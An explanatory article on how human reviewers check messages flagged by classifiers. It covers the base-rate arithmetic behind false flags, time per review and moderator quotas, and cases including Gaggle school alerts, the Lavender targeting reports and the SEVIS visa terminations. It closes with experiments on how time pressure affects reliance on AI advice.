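# Human Review of Machine-Flagged Messages under Time Pressure

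## How a flagged message reaches a human reviewer

Schools, social media companies, intelligence agencies and immigration authorities use software to scan posts, chats, emails and intercepted messages. When the software finds something that may break a rule or show a threat, it raises an alert, or *flag*. In many of these systems, a human *reviewer* must then confirm or reject the flag before the writer faces serious consequences.

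Organisations rely on the reviewer to catch the software's many mistakes. The reviewer's success depends largely on making an *independent check*, a judgement based on the message and its context rather than the machine's verdict. Two psychological tendencies can interfere with this. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Anchoring* is the tendency for the first answer people see to influence their own later judgement. A reviewer who sees "threat: 94%" before reading the message is vulnerable to both.

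### One message, step by step

Suppose someone types to a friend, "If Dan is late again I'm going to kill him." Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) gives a good public description of the route such a message commonly takes to a human reviewer. The British communications regulator wrote it after two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook and YouTube. It deals mainly with public posts, but most of the steps also apply in schools and security agencies.

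A message must first enter a system that scans it. School monitoring software scans whatever pupils write on school accounts and devices. A platform scans what its users upload, often by first comparing it with a database of known forbidden material. A new sentence about Dan matches nothing in that database, so it goes on to a classifier, a program trained on examples that people have labelled. Some organisations instead use a large language model and give it the rule in plain words.

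The classifier gives the message about Dan a score, say 0.91 out of 1. Somebody in the organisation has chosen a *threshold*, the score above which the software flags a message. If the threshold is 0.85, the software flags the message about Dan. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also more jokes. Some companies also set a much higher threshold, above which the software removes a post with no human involved. Ofcom describes this as common for spam.

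Flags then wait in a queue. Meta has disclosed that it orders its queue by how likely a reviewer is to confirm the violation, how fast the post is spreading and how severe the harm would be. Ofcom points out that moderators who finish all the high-confidence flags could always turn to progressively larger pools of items with lower scores. The number of reviewers therefore strongly affects which messages a human sees.

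When the message about Dan reaches the front of the queue, it appears on a reviewer's screen. A typical screen shows the message or an excerpt, the rule it may have broken, often the score, and buttons to confirm the flag, reject it or pass the message to someone senior. It may well leave out the conversation around the message, and it can't show that Dan is the writer's brother. This is a serious gap. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of hate speech on Twitter, looked at harmless-looking tweets that classifiers had scored as highly hateful. For a substantial share, usually replies, the text alone was not enough to tell whether they were hateful.

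If the reviewer decides that a post breaks a platform's rules, the post comes down and its author may lose the account. Moderators can also refer illegal content to the police. The author can normally appeal the decision.

### Who the reviewers are, and what a wrong confirmation costs

Platform moderators are company staff or subcontractors, and their mistakes are the easiest to undo, since a platform can restore a post. The exception is a referral to the police. In 2024 prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations into people whose social media accounts had posted child abuse material, because strangers had hijacked the accounts. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) attributes the figure to the head of the state's cybercrime unit. The flags apparently identified the material correctly but pointed to the wrong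 people, and a prosecutor had to read every referral to find that out.

In schools the reviewers are administrators, counsellors and safety officers. The Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican. When asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle, the monitoring program her school used, flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Her mother said the context showed that the message was not a threat, but a Tennessee law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to police immediately, which gives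 staff little reason to weigh context. Gaggle's chief executive said the school system had not used the product as intended.

Officers in Polk County, Florida, reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. It is not known how many of those were mistakes.

A flag can do harm even if nobody confirms it, because the reviewer has still read the message. Newsday reported that records released by schools in Vancouver, Washington, show the software may have outed at least six students to school officials after they wrote about being gay or transgender, or about gender dysphoria.

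Intelligence analysts read messages that an agency has intercepted in bulk and then filtered with search terms such as an email address. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) that the intrusion on privacy increases with each stage of this process. According to the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021), a commentary on the judgment, the court found that safeguards are most needed when an analyst examines the material. An analyst who wrongly confirms a flagged message can cause someone to be put under further surveillance or have their name passed to a foreign service. That person will usually never hear of it, so cannot appeal.

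Immigration officers use the flagged message as evidence about whether somebody may enter or stay in a country. A mistake can leave that person without a visa, or lead to detention and removal. Some of the people affected are abroad at the time and have few ways to contest the decision.

### Why most flags are wrong when the target is rare

How much the reviewer has to correct depends on four quantities. The *base rate* is the share of all scanned messages that are what the software is looking for. *Recall* is the share of the messages sought that the software flags. The false-flag rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake. *Precision*, the share of flags that are correct, follows from the other three:

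precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-flag rate × (1 − base rate))

A hypothetical system scans 10 million messages a day, of which 100 are real threats, a base rate of 0.001%. Its classifier is good, with 90% recall, and it flags only 0.1% of harmless messages. It therefore catches 90 of the threats, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless messages. Reviewers receive about 10,090 flags, 90 of them real threats, so precision is about 0.9%.

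Better recall hardly helps. A classifier that caught all 100 threats would still have a precision of only about 1%. For half the flags to be right at the same recall, the software would have to flag about nine harmless messages per million and not a thousand per million, an improvement of more than a hundredfold. What changes the picture is the base rate, as the same classifier shows when threats are more common:

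| Real threats per 10 million messages | Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

The number of false alarms depends heavily on who gets scanned. Writing about proposed European rules on private messages, Wilde argues that scanning a targeted group raises the base rate, while scanning everyone guarantees many false alarms.

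By the same arithmetic, nearly all the accuracy of the final result has to come from the reviewers. If they check all 10,090 flags independently and get 99% of them right, which would be remarkable, they confirm 89 of the 90 real threats. They also confirm 100 harmless messages, so more than half of the people they identify as threats are innocent. If they accept every flag, they identify about 10,000 innocent people as threats.

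One could object that the numbers in the example are rigged. If anything they are kind to the software. Researchers at the North Rhine-Westphalia unit tested image classifiers on evidence that police had already seized and found false-flag rates of 5 to 7%, at least fifty times the rate assumed here, though they had tuned those classifiers to miss as little as possible. Real base rates can be lower as well. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), a report on companies that voluntarily scan private communications for child sexual abuse, includes figures from Microsoft, which scanned 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified 0.00027% of them as abuse material. That is under three per million, against ten per million in the example. (It counts what Microsoft identified, so the true share may be higher.)

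Some scanners look for very rare things and are still almost always right. According to the same report, Google's software flagged 1,834 items in 2024, and human reviewers failed to confirm only 10. That software uses hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known abuse images. False matches are so unusual that correct ones outnumber them even when very few of the scanned files are abuse images. A newly typed threat has no fingerprint on any list, so a classifier has to judge it from the wording.

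Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, is a harder case because it does use software to look for grooming. Its moderators took no action on 20% of the cases the software flagged as grooming in 2023 and 13% in 2024. At face value, that means a precision of 80%, then 87%. Precision could be that high because grooming is fairly common on Yubo, or because the company set a high threshold for flagging. But Yubo's figures are closer to an *acceptance rate*, the share of flags that reviewers confirm, which would also be high if moderators were going along with the software.

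Lurye found that school officials in Lawrence, Kansas, judged almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts over ten months to be non-issues, and that over 200 of these false alarms came from homework. One former student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

### What an audit of Twitter found

Figures like these cover only messages that the software flagged. To measure base rate and recall, somebody has to label a random sample of all messages, flagged or not, which is expensive enough that few people have done it. The largest attempt for hate speech is *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), which drew 540,000 tweets from a complete snapshot of the 375 million public tweets of a single day in September 2022. The sample covered eight languages and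 four English-speaking countries. Three native speakers labelled each tweet against Twitter's policy at the time.

On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, though two-thirds of internet users say they often encounter hate, and 0.025% were violent hate speech. Hateful tweets were 290 times as common as the threats in the invented example, which should make the classifiers' job much easier.

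One research team tested widely used open-source classifiers, Perspective API (a commercial tool for scoring abusive language) and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model that was new in late 2025. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Newer models may do better, and outsiders could not test platforms' private classifiers, which can draw on a user's history.

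The classifiers mainly struggled to tell hate from rudeness. Of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% on average were merely offensive, with insults and swearing that attacked no protected group. Others quoted hateful remarks to report or condemn them. Raising the threshold would only partly help, because many false alarms have very high scores.

Published test results can overstate how well a classifier will work on real messages. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues used a broader definition of hate and found it in 0.7% of tweets. They tested the same models on three kinds of data and measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The models averaged 87.2% on purpose-built test sentences, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on a random sample of real tweets. An organisation that buys a classifier because it scored well on purpose-built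 sentences will send its reviewers far more false positives than that score suggests.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which were hateful. About half of all hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores, but if a platform flagged everything in that range, about 4.5% of its flags would be correct on these averages. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that software should choose which tweets moderators read and moderators should make the decisions, and they simulate how many moderators that would take.

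This division of labour is sensible if the people can tell the one from the other 21. In the audit, annotators had training, written guidelines and regular attention checks, but they agreed only moderately on whether a tweet was hateful, offensive or neutral. They scored 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore assumed three independent reviewers for every tweet in their simulation, but noted that on large platforms a single reviewer, or no human at all, makes many of the decisions.

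## How long reviewers spend on each flag

Asking three people to judge every message separately triples the work, and a single reviewer often has well under a minute per message already. The time available is a matter of division:

seconds per flag = reviewers × working seconds per reviewer ÷ flags

The hypothetical system that scans 10 million messages a day sends its reviewers about 10,090 flags. If 20 analysts each spend seven hours a day on these flags, they have 140 hours in total, or about 50 seconds per flag. If three analysts had to judge every flag independently, each would have about 17 seconds per flag.

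The organisation controls every number in this formula, including the number of flags. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a moderation team should balance the volume of flags against the number of reviewers it has, and it can change that volume by moving the threshold. By choosing the threshold, the organisation therefore also decides how long reviewers have for each flag. If the hypothetical organisation lowered its threshold until the software flagged 0.2% of harmless messages instead of 0.1%, the analysts would receive about 20,000 flags a day and have 25 seconds for each, half as long as before. The software would catch at most ten more threats.

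### What an independent check takes

Fifty seconds is plenty of time to read "If Dan is late again I'm going to kill him," but it may not be enough to find out what the writer meant, because most of the evidence is outside the message. The times below are rough estimates for a message of this kind, assuming that the reviewer reads about four words a second and can open the rest of the conversation.

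| What the reviewer has to look at | What that involves | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| The message | Reading ten words and recalling the rule | 5–10 seconds |
| The thread | Reading 20 surrounding messages of about 15 words | 75 seconds |
| The speaker | Opening the writer's history, working out who Dan is | 30–60 seconds |
| Dialect and slang | Looking up an unfamiliar phrase or asking someone who knows it | 0–60 seconds |
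| Irony and other readings | Thinking of a harmless meaning and testing it against the thread | 15–30 seconds |
| The decision | Choosing a rule and recording a reason | 10–20 seconds |

Reviewing a flag takes between a little over two and a little over four minutes in total. At three minutes per flag, the organisation would need 72 analysts, but it has 20.

Not every flag needs all of this. A reviewer can recognise an essay about *Macbeth* in a few seconds. If the analysts settled the easy flags in 15 seconds each, they would have time for a three-minute check on roughly one flag in five. That is probably the best use of their time, but it only works if they can tell an easy flag from a hard one in 15 seconds. One reviewer will see the message about Dan as an obvious joke, another will see it as an obvious threat, and neither will think it needs the longer check. The Tennessee girl's joke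 would also have looked like an easy flag to a reviewer who didn't know about her friends' teasing.

A reviewer who runs out of time still has to press a button, so the default choice matters a great deal. TSPA suggests that it can be worth encouraging reviewers to err on the side of acting when somebody may be in imminent physical danger, even if that produces several wrong confirmations for every real case missed. This is reasonable when the reviewer has done the check and is still unsure, but it is a different policy when the doubt comes from lack of time. If the 20 analysts ran out of time on half of the 10,000 false flags and confirmed them as a precaution, they would identify 5,000 innocent people as threats in one day.

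Organisations can also shorten the check. TSPA suggests, among other things, keyboard shortcuts, fewer options, and highlighted keywords that help reviewers quickly find the relevant part of a long text. Shortcuts are harmless, since they leave more time for thought. Highlighting is riskier with a message like the one about Dan, where it would draw the reviewer's eye to "kill" and away from "late again".

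Guidelines can also shorten the check by telling reviewers how far back to look in a user's history, whether to open links and which information to ignore. A reviewer who isn't allowed to look at the user's history will finish sooner but will miss context it could provide, such as who a person named in the message is.

### The quotas moderators work under

Social media companies measure review time, or handling time, from the logs of moderators' software. They commonly set a target and track the share of cases that exceed it. Laws can add to the time pressure. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, for example, required platforms to deal with some complaints within a fixed period. Complaints usually spend most of that period in the queue, but a company that keeps missing the deadline can only hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases, or get them to decide faster.

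*To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) draws on in-depth interviews with 16 moderators in India, where platforms outsource a lot of moderation. Their employers routinely gave them around 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, as Tania Chatterjee explained in the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That is 19 seconds per item without breaks, or 17 with an hour off. Chatterjee puts it at 15 to 20 seconds. Some items came from user reports and others from an algorithm. The people who posted them lived in the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, so a moderator in India was unlikely to know all the local slang.

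At three minutes each, 160 difficult items would fill a moderator's whole shift and leave no time for the other 1,340 in the quota. Chatterjee watched some of the moderators work over a shared screen and saw them adapt by picking out whatever they could assess quickly, which left the complicated cases in the queue.

The number of steps in the software also influenced moderators' decisions. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, and moderators were more likely to remove problematic posts. A post that should only have been made less visible could be removed because removal was quicker.

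Chatterjee also found that moderators were more likely to rely on automation tools to remove flagged words or phrases, because this was quicker than assessing the post independently. In that situation the moderator may not trust the software at all. Agreeing with it is simply the fastest way through the queue, which makes this a separate mechanism from automation bias, though the person flagged would not notice any difference. (Psychologists have also run experiments on whether a short deadline makes people more inclined to follow a machine's advice.)

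Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common these habits are, and people who agree to talk to a researcher about a hard job may have more complaints than their colleagues. But the time pressure is well supported. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on separate fieldwork in India with 38 interviews, also found that moderators work to targets for both quantity and quality and often have to decide within a few seconds. *Engineered precarities* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, likewise describes moderators and data workers under pressure to meet requirements for volume and accuracy.

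Individual figures need more care. *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), quotes a moderator who had to handle 700 to 1,000 cases in a normal shift and said this meant 7 to 12 seconds for each. But even 1,000 cases in an eight-hour shift would leave 29 seconds each. He may have had other duties, or a target for screen time that left out loading and waiting. Either way, "7 to 12 seconds" is probably closer to a target than to the average time he spent on each case.

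An accuracy target should push moderators to spend longer on each flag, since those who guess will make mistakes. How much it helps depends on how the company checks for mistakes. According to TSPA, quality scores come from re-checks, in which a colleague, a subject expert or a dedicated quality reviewer judges a past decision again. A second reviewer who sees the same excerpt without its thread will tend to make the same mistake and record the first decision as correct.

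### What more reviewing time would cost

A company could answer that it can't afford longer checks at its scale. The audit of Twitter by Tonneau and colleagues includes a simulation that estimates the cost. The researchers ranked tweets by combining a classifier's hatefulness score with the engagement each tweet received in its first ten minutes. Simulated moderators then worked down the list from the top. The outcome was the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that the moderators would have prevented by acting soon after the tweets were posted, a proxy for how many people would have been spared seeing them.

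With the numbers of moderators that the company, by then renamed X, reported in 2023, the simulated workforce prevented an average of 24.5% of this exposure across the six languages with published staffing. The moderators noticeably reduced exposure in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a high level of protection in German. Arabic needed at least ten times as many for comparable protection, partly because there was more to review and partly because the classifiers were worse at ranking Arabic content.

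Tonneau and colleagues then priced the work at 20 dollars an hour, adjusted for purchasing power in each country. Preventing 80% of the exposure would cost about 21 million dollars a year in German, less than half of the 50-million-euro maximum fine under the German law then in force. In English it would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's global annual revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. In all eight languages together it would cost 7.9% of that revenue.

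These costs rise in proportion to the time each review takes. If every review took 30% longer, reviewing all eight languages would cost more than 10% of revenue. Tonneau and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, since platforms probably use fewer than three reviewers per tweet.

A rough calculation shows how review time affects staffing. The audit's estimate of 225,000 hateful original tweets a day in the eight languages, at 0.29% of all tweets, implies a total of very roughly 78 million. The top 3.2% of scores, which hold about half of the hateful tweets, come to some 2.5 million tweets a day. At the Indian quota of 19 seconds per item, about 1,900 moderators working seven hours each could read all of those once. At three minutes per tweet, this would take about 18,000 people, and three independent readings would take 54,000. Putting the tweets with the most engagement first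 greatly reduces the staff needed, because most tweets reach few people, which is why the simulated costs look manageable.

Leaving part of the queue unread also balances the formula. Five months after the researchers' sample day, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had gone, and hateful tweets were barely more likely to disappear than harmless ones. Violent hate was about as likely to disappear as other hate. Twitter removed scams and adult content much more often, so it evidently could enforce rules when it put resources into them. An unread flag is a good outcome for somebody whom the software flagged by mistake, but the worst one for the target of a real threat. A school or an intelligence agency cannot easily defend leaving threats in a queue, so it is more likely to tell its reviewers to hurry.

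### Twenty seconds to approve a strike

Quotas and simulations concern how long reviewers are supposed to take. Two widely quoted accounts of how long they actually took come from military targeting, where software rated people, and immigration enforcement, where officials matched names against a police database. Neither involved alerts about messages, but the comparison is useful because in both cases a computer produced a list and a person had to approve it before something serious happened to the people on it.

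In 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 and Local Call that the army had used a system nicknamed Lavender to generate tens of thousands of human targets in Gaza, all alleged members of the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up to that investigation, officers admitted to spending only 20 seconds approving an individual strike. They knew that Lavender picked the wrong person in about 10% of cases, even by the army's own loose criteria. Many of them checked only that the target was a man.

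A precision of about 90% is far better than most message classifiers achieve, and it makes approval without checking feel safe because nine in ten approvals will be right. But about 100 of every 1,000 people approved would be there by mistake. In twenty seconds an officer can establish a target's sex but not much else, so the check could remove only the women among those 100. It would miss a male neighbour of a militant, or a man who had the militant's old phone.

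The Israeli army rejected this account. In an April 2024 statement to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

The 20-second figure is an estimate from officers' memories, reported by a single investigation, and outsiders can't tell how many officers worked this way or for how long. Six people describing the same practice is better evidence than one, but if all six served in similar units, their accounts could be accurate for those units without being true of the army as a whole.

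Even if the 20-second figure is exactly right, it doesn't show that haste caused the approvals. The officers also said that their superiors had loosened the criteria for choosing targets and raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept. Commanders who wanted many targets quickly may have given officers 20 seconds because they did not want much checking. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch similarly told the magazine that how an army uses such systems is a human decision.

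### Fifteen minutes for 735 students

In spring 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security ended thousands of foreign students' records in SEVIS, the database universities use to check whether a student may study and work in the country. One of the students, Akshar Patel, sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) records the answers that Andre Watson, a senior Homeland Security official, gave when Judge Ana Reyes asked him how this had happened.

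Watson's department ran the names of just under 1.3 million foreign students, in batches, through the National Crime Information Center, a police database that includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged. More than 16,000 names produced a hit. That number fell to 13,900, and then to just over 6,400 after staff checked whether each student was the person in the database.

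Homeland Security sent these to the State Department, which issues visas, in a series of daily spreadsheets. All 6,400 came back. The State Department revoked the visas of more than 3,000 students whose visas were still valid, and the others had visas that were already out of date. (An expired visa is not in itself a problem for a student who is already in the country.)

Judge Jeffrey White, who heard related lawsuits in California, wrote that after receiving the lists the State Department took "approximately fifteen minutes" to decide that all the records should go. Reason's *Trump's Mass Cancellation of Student Visas* quotes the passage, and anybody who read it would conclude that the department disposed of 6,400 people in a quarter of an hour. The emails that Judge Reyes went through with Watson show something else. They concern one list, which held 735 names, Patel's among them:

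- On 1 April at 4:58 p.m., Watson emailed the list to the State Department.
- On 2 April at 3:35 p.m., a State Department official replied. Those with valid visas were on one tab of the spreadsheet, and the official asked how Homeland Security would like to prioritise revoking them. Those without were on another tab, and the official asked Homeland Security to terminate their SEVIS records.
- On 2 April at 3:50 p.m., a division chief at Homeland Security gave the instruction to terminate everyone.

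The fifteen minutes was therefore the time Homeland Security took, and the State Department had held the list for almost 23 hours. Watson testified that its replies to the other lists arrived about once a week over at least three weeks. The division chief's instruction went further than the State Department's request, because the department had not asked for the termination of the students with valid visas.

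Fifteen minutes for 735 names is about 1.2 seconds each. The State Department's time per name is unknown because Watson did not know how many people worked on the list. If one person had started at nine in the morning, each name would have had about 32 seconds, while ten people could have spent more than five minutes on each. The official's email mentions running the data "against our systems", which suggests that a computer sorted the names by whether each visa was valid. Watson did not know what the State Department had examined and had seen no reasons for its decisions.

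Earlier in the process, Homeland Security's own staff had much more time. Watson said that 10 to 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, worked on the search for two to three weeks. If those employees had spent all of that time on the 16,000 hits, they would have had between two and a half and eight minutes per hit, about as long as a careful check of a message takes. Watson described their work as a "case-by-case review" and said they had sorted the hits by charge and case outcome.

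Police in Texas had cited Patel for reckless driving because he was speeding, and the case was dismissed. He had already told the government about it at least twice. His name still went to the State Department and came back, and his record was terminated with the explanation "failure to maintain status, criminal hit and/or visa revocation". The government's lawyer told Judge Reyes that Patel had been in the country lawfully all along and that the explanation was the wrong one to select. When she asked whether anybody had looked at Patel's case and decided that he should no longer be in the United States, Watson answered only that staff had scrutinised each record for criminal history.

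Judge White read Watson's testimony to mean that the staff individually assessed only whether the person in one database was the person in the other. The staff did this well. The government later found 23 false matches out of some 6,400. If White is right, the staff had enough time but used it to answer the wrong question, and giving them twice as long would not have helped Patel.

A check may have spared somebody. Reason reports about 4,700 terminated records, fewer than the 6,400 names that came back, but the two counts may cover different dates or groups. *Visa and immigration policy*, an American Institute of Physics guide last updated in March 2026, concludes that it remains unclear whether a review at either department spared anyone.

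The government restored the SEVIS records after students sued across the country, but this did not bring back the visas. In the California case, described in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*, an injunction modified in November 2025 bars the government from undoing the restorations while the lawsuit continues.

In DeHeng Law Offices' *Motion for Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2025), lawyers for some of the students describe Jing Tao, a doctoral student in Texas. She had called the police during an argument with her boyfriend, and officers took her into custody as a precaution but did not charge her. In July 2025 her visa was still revoked. She had not seen her parents for more than two years, but she could not visit them because she would have needed a new visa to return.

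An average like 1.2 seconds per name can't show how long the division chief spent on any particular student. He may have looked at three names closely and skimmed the rest, or opened the spreadsheet only to see how many rows it had. He may also have relied on work his colleagues had done before the list went out. But the average does limit how many names he could have checked closely. Fifteen minutes allows at most five three-minute checks, so at least 730 of the 735 students cannot have had one from him in that time. A long average doesn't guarantee careful checks either. In Patel's case, Homeland Security's staff may have had several minutes for each hit, and a dismissed speeding case still went through as a criminal record.

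## What time pressure does to human judgement of machine advice

Patel's case doesn't show how much of the damage came from haste and how much from the question staff were told to answer, but experiments can separate the two. Researchers show people a machine's advice on a series of cases, set a time limit on some of the cases, and compare how often people follow wrong advice with and without the limit.

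In most of the experiments below, people rely more on the machine's advice when they are hurried. The effect ranges from small to large, and in a few designs it disappears or reverses. None of the experiments used flagged messages. In the closest one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

For *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged the same 20 with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred when three-quarters of the time had gone. Experts could still answer after the countdown ended.

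The researchers measured reliance by how far each expert had moved towards the AI system's number:

reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Suppose an expert estimates 30% on her own, the AI system's estimate is 50%, and she revises hers to 40% in the second round. She has moved halfway to the system's estimate, so her reliance is 0.5. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

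Average reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. Each average covers 280 judgements, ten from each of 28 experts. Rosbach and colleagues averaged each expert's scores and compared the 28 pairs of averages, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other and treating all 280 as independent would overstate the evidence. If the countdown had no effect, a rise this large would turn up in about one experiment in 200 (p = 0.005).

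That test could only detect a rise. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues used a stricter test that could also detect a fall, and found 0.48 against 0.54 (p = 0.017). Those figures imply a true difference between about 0.01 and 0.11, so the effect is probably real, but it could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate of 0.06.

The measure also counts any change from the expert's first estimate as reliance, even a move away from the machine's advice. An expert who said 30%, saw 50% and then said 20% would score 0.25. People who judge the same image twice rarely give the same number, and hurried estimates are probably more erratic. The experts' unaided estimates missed the truth by 13.6 points on average without the countdown and 15.3 with it. Some of the extra reliance may therefore be noise.

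A more direct measure is how often bad advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues used a cutoff of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 judgements, an expert who had been on the right side of the cutoff when working alone moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Of these, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without. The errors made under the countdown were larger, averaging 28 percentage points against 19 without it, but 19 cases per condition is weak evidence.

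The 7% rate understates how often experts gave way when they were right and the AI system was wrong. It is calculated from all 560 judgements, including those where the AI system was right or the expert was already wrong.

### Catching the machine's mistakes

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class and told them that the AI system advising them was 85% accurate. Each worker then judged 36 students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight cases where the system had been right, the researchers reversed its answer before showing it, to give the workers mistakes to find.

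Participants rejected 48% of the planted mistakes when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The rejection rate rose by about one percentage point per extra second, but the plausible range is wide, from 0.1 to 1.8, because each person saw only two planted mistakes at each time limit.

If the 20 analysts in the earlier example accepted false flags as often as these participants accepted planted mistakes, they would confirm about 5,200 of the 10,000 false flags at ten seconds each, and 3,300 at 25 seconds. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers chose mistakes that a trained participant had the knowledge to catch, while a reviewer who sees one line of a private joke may not know enough to catch the false flag, however long she looks.

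*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar jump in a larger experiment, in which 316 online participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Half of the participants saw two timers on the screen, one for the 20-minute session and one suggesting 60 seconds per alien.

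When the recommendation appeared alongside the puzzle, people without timers gave the system's answer in 41% of the cases where that answer was wrong or second-best. With timers, the figure was 59% (p = 0.008). Some people would have made the same mistake alone, so neither figure reflects only the machine's influence, but the 18-point gap is hard to explain without the timers.

In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off for the same 159 people in five-minute blocks. The rise was only from 51% to 56%, which could easily be chance. It was probably small because people who had worked through a timed block kept working fast after the timers disappeared.

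### Fake hotel reviews

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) describes the task most like message review, which was deciding whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The 302 online workers each gave an answer, saw a classifier's verdict, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

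They used two measures of appropriate reliance:

- Rightly taking advice: among the cases where the person was wrong at first and the machine was right, the share in which the person switched to the correct answer.
- Rightly refusing advice: among the cases where the person was right at first and the machine was wrong, the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

A reviewer who always follows the machine's advice scores 1 on taking advice and 0 on refusing it, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. A good reviewer needs to score well on both.

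Every participant worked under three kinds of pressure. In the mildest, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. In another, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, participants earned the bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Time pressure lowered both measures, but the drop was statistically significant only among participants who saw ChatGPT's explanation of the verdict. Participants averaged 20 seconds per review with the limit and 30 without it, so they rushed even though they had time to spare.

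In Haduong and Smith's study, time pressure made people worse at telling good machine advice from bad. Their scores for rightly taking advice and for rightly rejecting it both fell, which means they switched to the machine's answer less often when they should have and more often when they shouldn't have. Haduong and Smith conclude that time pressure made people rely more on the machine, but heavier reliance alone would have raised the first score. For a person wrongly flagged, this poorer judgement is just as dangerous as deference.

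The evidence is limited because each participant judged only eight reviews under the time limit, four of them with wrong advice. People judge about 55% of these reviews correctly without advice, so each participant had roughly two chances to rightly reject wrong advice. This low accuracy also means that participants had little independent skill for time pressure to reduce.

Putting money at stake, by contrast, slowed participants down but barely changed their accuracy. Those who could lose 80 cents took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer over the machine's advice, and those who also saw ChatGPT's explanations became worse at rejecting wrong advice. When moderation companies set accuracy targets alongside quotas, fear of a penalty could likewise make reviewers slower without making them more accurate.

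### When hurry doesn't help the machine

Other researchers have found no effect of time pressure, or the opposite effect. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to look at a case from the time they had for the final decision. People followed the AI system's suggestions more when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of the time they had to look at a case depended on the task.

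This makes sense if people already have an answer in mind when the advice arrives. Changing it takes effort, so people with a short deadline are more likely to keep it. In the medicine puzzles, the machine's answer was on the screen from the start, and people with a short deadline were more likely to keep that answer instead. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied less on automation in time-critical situations, and a study of consumers' price judgements in which time pressure did not affect anchoring.

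In the most recent experiment, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026, *Offloading Score*) gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a small web application using any AI tools they liked. From recordings of the developers' screens and keystrokes, the researchers estimated how many steps each task would have taken without AI and what fraction of those steps the tools saved. The estimated fraction was 45% for the developers with one hour and 31% for those with four (p = 0.018).

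A simpler measure, the share of AI-written code that developers kept, was 15% in one group and 5% in the other, but with 20 people in each group this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). An organisation that records only whether reviewers accept the machine's answer could similarly miss that they were checking less.

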